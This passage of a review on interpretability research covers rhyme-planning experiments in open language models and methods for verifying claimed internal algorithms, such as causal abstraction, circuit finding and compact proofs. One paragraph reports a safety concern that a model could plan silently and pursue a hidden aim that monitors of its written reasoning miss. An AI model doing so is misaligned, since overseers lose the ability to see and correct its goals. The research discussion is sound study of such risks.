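| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads account for most of this shift. Changing only their output at the line break redirected the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole hidden state there at the best single layer. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

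Probes alone would have been misleading. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. Yet in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect. As with the facts that probes could read from HRM, the information was present, but the network did not seem to use it. The state at the line break may simply encode the sound of the word before it, without later computation using that state.

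### A stress test on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. The intervention was strong, but its effect was gone by the end of the line. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends on the poem's own rhyme.

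When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word had already appeared before the end, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. The unfiltered count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this is misleading because many of those lines just repeated "around".

The transcoders might have missed the real plan, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on them. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. When Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the line break with the one from the other poem, the model produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

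The simplest explanation is that these models select the rhyme as they generate it. Jacopin infers this from not finding a plan, and describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The patching also did not change the last word of the third line, so the model could still get the rhyme from it.

### Scale, method or position

| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
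|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average differences | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Lead towards the rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Changing rhyme features | End of the first line, mainly in larger models | Change, but suit the new rhyme no better |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Activation patching | Last word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
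| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Changing features; patching in one model | Just before the rhyme, in two models | Injected word often opens the line in two models |

Much of the disagreement comes from which positions the studies count. The open-model studies largely agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, find that Gemma 3 27B uses it and that the Qwen and Llama models they tested make little or no use of it. Jacopin's small models fit the same pattern. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they also count use of the last word of the first line.

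Evidence from that position is weaker because the position holds the word that the next line has to rhyme with, so changing it is much like changing the prompt. A model that improvised the line and then looked back for the rhyme would also change its ending. The line break is a better test because the model could have stored a choice there that goes beyond the word it has just read.

Two of the studies tested Qwen3 models and reached different conclusions about backward planning, so position doesn't explain the disagreement. Their different methods probably do. Maar and colleagues remove the first line before the model completes the second, so their test can detect even a slight leaning in the remaining words. Hanna and Ameisen keep pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the context.

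The more sensitive test may also detect something other than planning. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line on that subject may end in "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Averaging over many lines reduces this problem, but words that rhyme can still share a theme.

The two studies may have found similar mechanisms, although their conclusions differ. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. In the couplets they examined, these heads mattered mainly towards the end of the second line. Qwen-3 similarly looks up the rhyme late and occasionally prepares a short phrase for it. It seems more likely that these models plan backward over the last few words than that they build a whole line around its ending.

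Scale explains only part of the difference between models. Larger Qwen-3 models are better at choosing "an", and in all three model families Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme becomes easier to decode at the line break as models grow. But Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Architecture or training must matter too, but nobody has identified the specific cause.

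The studies also use different tools. In one Qwen model, Jacopin changed only which feature to inject, and the effect on the target word's probability went from a factor of 3.5 to 33,860, though the probability stayed below 1 per cent. Negative results that depend on a particular transcoder are therefore weak evidence, and the patching results deserve more weight.

Jacopin's controls also strengthen the Haiku result. Random directions had their largest effect just before the predicted word, so almost any intervention works best there. A general disturbance would not explain why the intervention in Haiku worked only at the line break, several words earlier.

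### One word in mind

Even in Haiku, this is a weaker form of planning than comparing routes. The rhyme experiments are evidence that the model meets two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning: it represents a possible ending, and that ending influences the line.

There is little evidence for the other condition, that the model evaluates where its options lead. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so Haiku had two candidates. But the strength of each word's activation could come directly from its sound and the poem's subject, since a carrot suggests a rabbit. Nobody has shown that the model computed what line each word would lead to and chose the word with the better line. The evidence for look-ahead in chess has a similar gap.

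Hanna and Ameisen raise the question partly for safety reasons, because a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue a hidden aim that people monitoring its written reasoning would miss. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3. Representing one future word in advance is a much more limited ability. However, the experiments on small open models can't establish the limits of frontier models.

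A test closer to the Sokoban trap levels would use a prompt where the model's first choice of rhyme leads to a bad line. For example, the prompt could require the second line to describe something that "rabbit" fits badly and "habit" fits well, with the conflict arising only from the words needed in the middle of the line. If the model evaluates where each ending leads, its representation of "rabbit" should weaken at the line break, before it writes any of the second line. If it only represents a likely rhyme, "rabbit" should stay strong until the words in the line start to conflict with it.

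## How far a claimed internal procedure can be verified

Two research teams tested Qwen3 models for backward planning and reached different conclusions, probably because they used different tests. Such disagreements are hard to settle without a definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Causal abstraction provides one. It requires a mapping from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables. When a researcher changes a hidden state, the network must do what the algorithm would do after the matching change to its variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation, which in plain notation is

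```
translate(network run after a change) = algorithm run after the matching change
```

The equation must hold for every change the mapping covers, but activation patching tests it one change at a time. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other methods in the same terms, including steering and sparse autoencoders.

### Two algorithms for a three-cell corridor

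Suppose a corridor has three cells, a, b and c, each either open (1) or blocked (0). A network has to say whether someone could walk the whole length, so the answer is yes only if all three cells are open. It could work from either end:

```
from the left:    u = a and b      answer = u and c
from the right:   v = b and c      answer = a and v
```

The two algorithms give the same answer for all eight possible corridors, so the answers alone cannot show which one the network uses. A researcher can instead run the network with only the first cell blocked and replace a hidden number with the value it has when the corridor is fully open. If the number stands for u, it changes from 0 to 1 and the answer becomes yes. If it stands for v, it was already 1, so the answer stays no.

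One such test can still support the wrong algorithm. For example, a network might compute both u and v and answer yes only if both are 1. With the first cell blocked, patching u changes the answer to yes, as it would under the left-hand algorithm. With the last cell blocked, patching v does the same, as it would under the right-hand algorithm. Two researchers could therefore find support for different algorithms in the same network. Blocking only the middle cell would show that both are wrong, because each algorithm would answer yes after its patch, but the network still answers no.

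### Several explanations for one network

Further testing doesn't always narrow the possible explanations of a network's behaviour to one. Méloux and colleagues examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they trained the networks on simple logical functions and searched for explanations in two ways. They either found a circuit, a subset of the network's components that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and looked for it in the network.

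Both methods produced many valid explanations. A single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. The number of explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two components each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either copy alone reproduces every answer, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Changing one component at a time rules out both single-copy circuits. If the input is 0, setting either copy to 1 changes the output to 1, and only a circuit containing both copies predicts both results.

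Different circuits can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When circuits are interchangeable, the choice between them matters little for a claim about the algorithm. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

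Méloux and colleagues accept that some purposes may not require a unique explanation. Either algorithm can predict which corridors the network will classify as open, but the choice between them matters when predicting what happens after a change to the network's hidden state.

### Mappings that fit too much

The mapping itself can also make a system appear to run an algorithm that it doesn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a system that receives two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. It stores whether the first pair matches, but computes its output separately, without using that stored value.

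Suppose a system stores two numbers, one for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer. Comparing them shows whether the second pair matches, so a mapping can redescribe the system as one that checks each pair and then compares the results. Under this description, changing "the first pair matches" means changing both stored numbers, so the output changes just as the two-step algorithm requires.

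Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as with text or digital pictures.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state would produce each possible output.
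- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, the mapping can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the hidden state, determine the algorithm's output after the change, and select a hidden state that produces that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments used distributed alignment search, which trains the mapping until changes to the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and a language model has to name the one who receives something. Models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned this task, yet a flexible mapping could still align the algorithm with them. Such a mapping also achieved a perfect score on models with random weights, at every size tested up to 410 million weights.

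The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned mappings failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. In a smaller experiment on pairs, one of the three algorithms never fitted well, probably because the mapping was still not flexible enough.

A natural remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which combine hidden numbers by weighted sums. In the experiment with names, linear mappings scored close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's progress on the task. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also mislead.

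They start from a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one hidden number controls the choice, with negative values for singular subjects, and another records the subject's gender but has no influence on the verb. A linear mapping can treat the sum of the two as one variable and their difference as another. With invented values, replacing only the sum gives:

```
                              gender   number   sum   difference
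"the man"                       -3       -1     -4       -2
"the woman"                      3       -1      2        4
"the man", sum replaced          0        2      2       -2
```

The value is now positive, so the model writes "are", as if a feminine subject required a plural verb. The intervention used gender to change a separate value that the model does use. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and alignment search found such features in experiments on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

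This problem most affects studies that train a mapping to make interventions succeed. It affects Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiments less, because the researchers trained their probes only to read future moves.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even with a clear standard, finding the right components can take too long. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues has 96 channels, so there are 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, ways to choose which belong in a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of feed-forward network. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may still have structure that makes their circuits easier to find.

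Many methods find a circuit by removing components one at a time and leaving out each one whose removal does little harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this can leave a circuit too large. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not, so testing them one at a time makes both look necessary.

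*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the test inputs with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore used verification software to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every small change to a picture within set limits. In four image tasks, circuits found from sample inputs met this standard in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases.

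The certified circuits were slightly larger on average, and each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The guarantee covers only whether the circuit reproduces the network's output, so a researcher still has to work out what the circuit computes.

### From sampled swaps to proofs

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation more thoroughly than a few chosen patches do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which hidden activity a researcher can swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher then makes many such swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes.

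In the corridor example, suppose the explanation is that a hidden number represents u. Blocking only the first cell and blocking only the middle cell both make u equal to 0, so swapping the number between these two cases should not change the answer. If the number actually represents v, it is 1 when the first cell is blocked and 0 when the middle cell is blocked. Copying the 1 into the case where the middle cell is blocked then changes the answer from no to yes, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

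Redwood Research used the method on a small language model and on a network that checks whether brackets balance. Brinkmann and colleagues used it on their six-layer tree solver. One weakness is that an explanation passes more easily if it claims less. For example, an explanation that treats the whole network as a single step allows no swaps that could prove it wrong. Sampling can also miss rare failures.

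A proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of how a model works into proofs that the model reaches a minimum accuracy. The proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, so a more faithful explanation should guarantee a higher accuracy for a proof of the same length.

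They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies what it attends to. The proofs use more or less of this explanation:

| Method of proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
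|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's separate paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct paths | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee changes. Analysing the paths separately cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower the guarantee much more because they rely on approximations. With a cruder limit on the errors in one approximation, the guarantee fell to 0.0003 per cent.

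Gross and colleagues say that the build-up of small errors is a major obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of up to 0.01. Random errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total of roughly 0.1 or less. Without an explanation for why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1.

The networks in the table have only about 8,300 weights each, compared with 1.29 million in the Sokoban network, and lack the feed-forward blocks and normalisation of ordinary transformers. Gross and colleagues checked the method on another 604 networks with different input lengths, but these were still toy models. The newer guarantees from Hadad and colleagues apply to standard image classifiers used to test verification software, and they say verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

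For larger networks, researchers mostly have to rely on statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied a set of tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the ideal standard, while those discovered in trained models met it to varying degrees. In two circuits, removing a fifth of the connections barely changed how well the circuit matched the model.

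### Claims that make new predictions

A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is better supported if the researcher fixes the mapping between the two first and then uses it to predict something it was not fitted to. A researcher who can adjust the mapping after every failure can make almost any algorithm fit. The flexible mappings that scored perfectly on random models failed this prediction test when the names changed.

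The easiest way to test a claimed procedure is usually to try new inputs. The claim that DT-Net gives the same answers as dead-end filling held for mazes with loops, with a 98.8 per cent match overall, but failed when the start had several exits.

New interventions can test claims about the steps inside a network. If plan activity fades with distance, as Taufeeque and colleagues propose, stronger weights should help on larger boards, and the strengthened network did solve a 40-by-40 level. A mapping that only matched the network's past behaviour would have given no reason to try this. But any explanation in which a signal fades with distance makes the same prediction, so the success is stronger evidence for the fading than for the detailed account of how each route grows. Testing that account requires a change for which the rival explanations predict different routes, just as the corridor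 with a blocked middle cell separates algorithms that give the same result when only an end is blocked.
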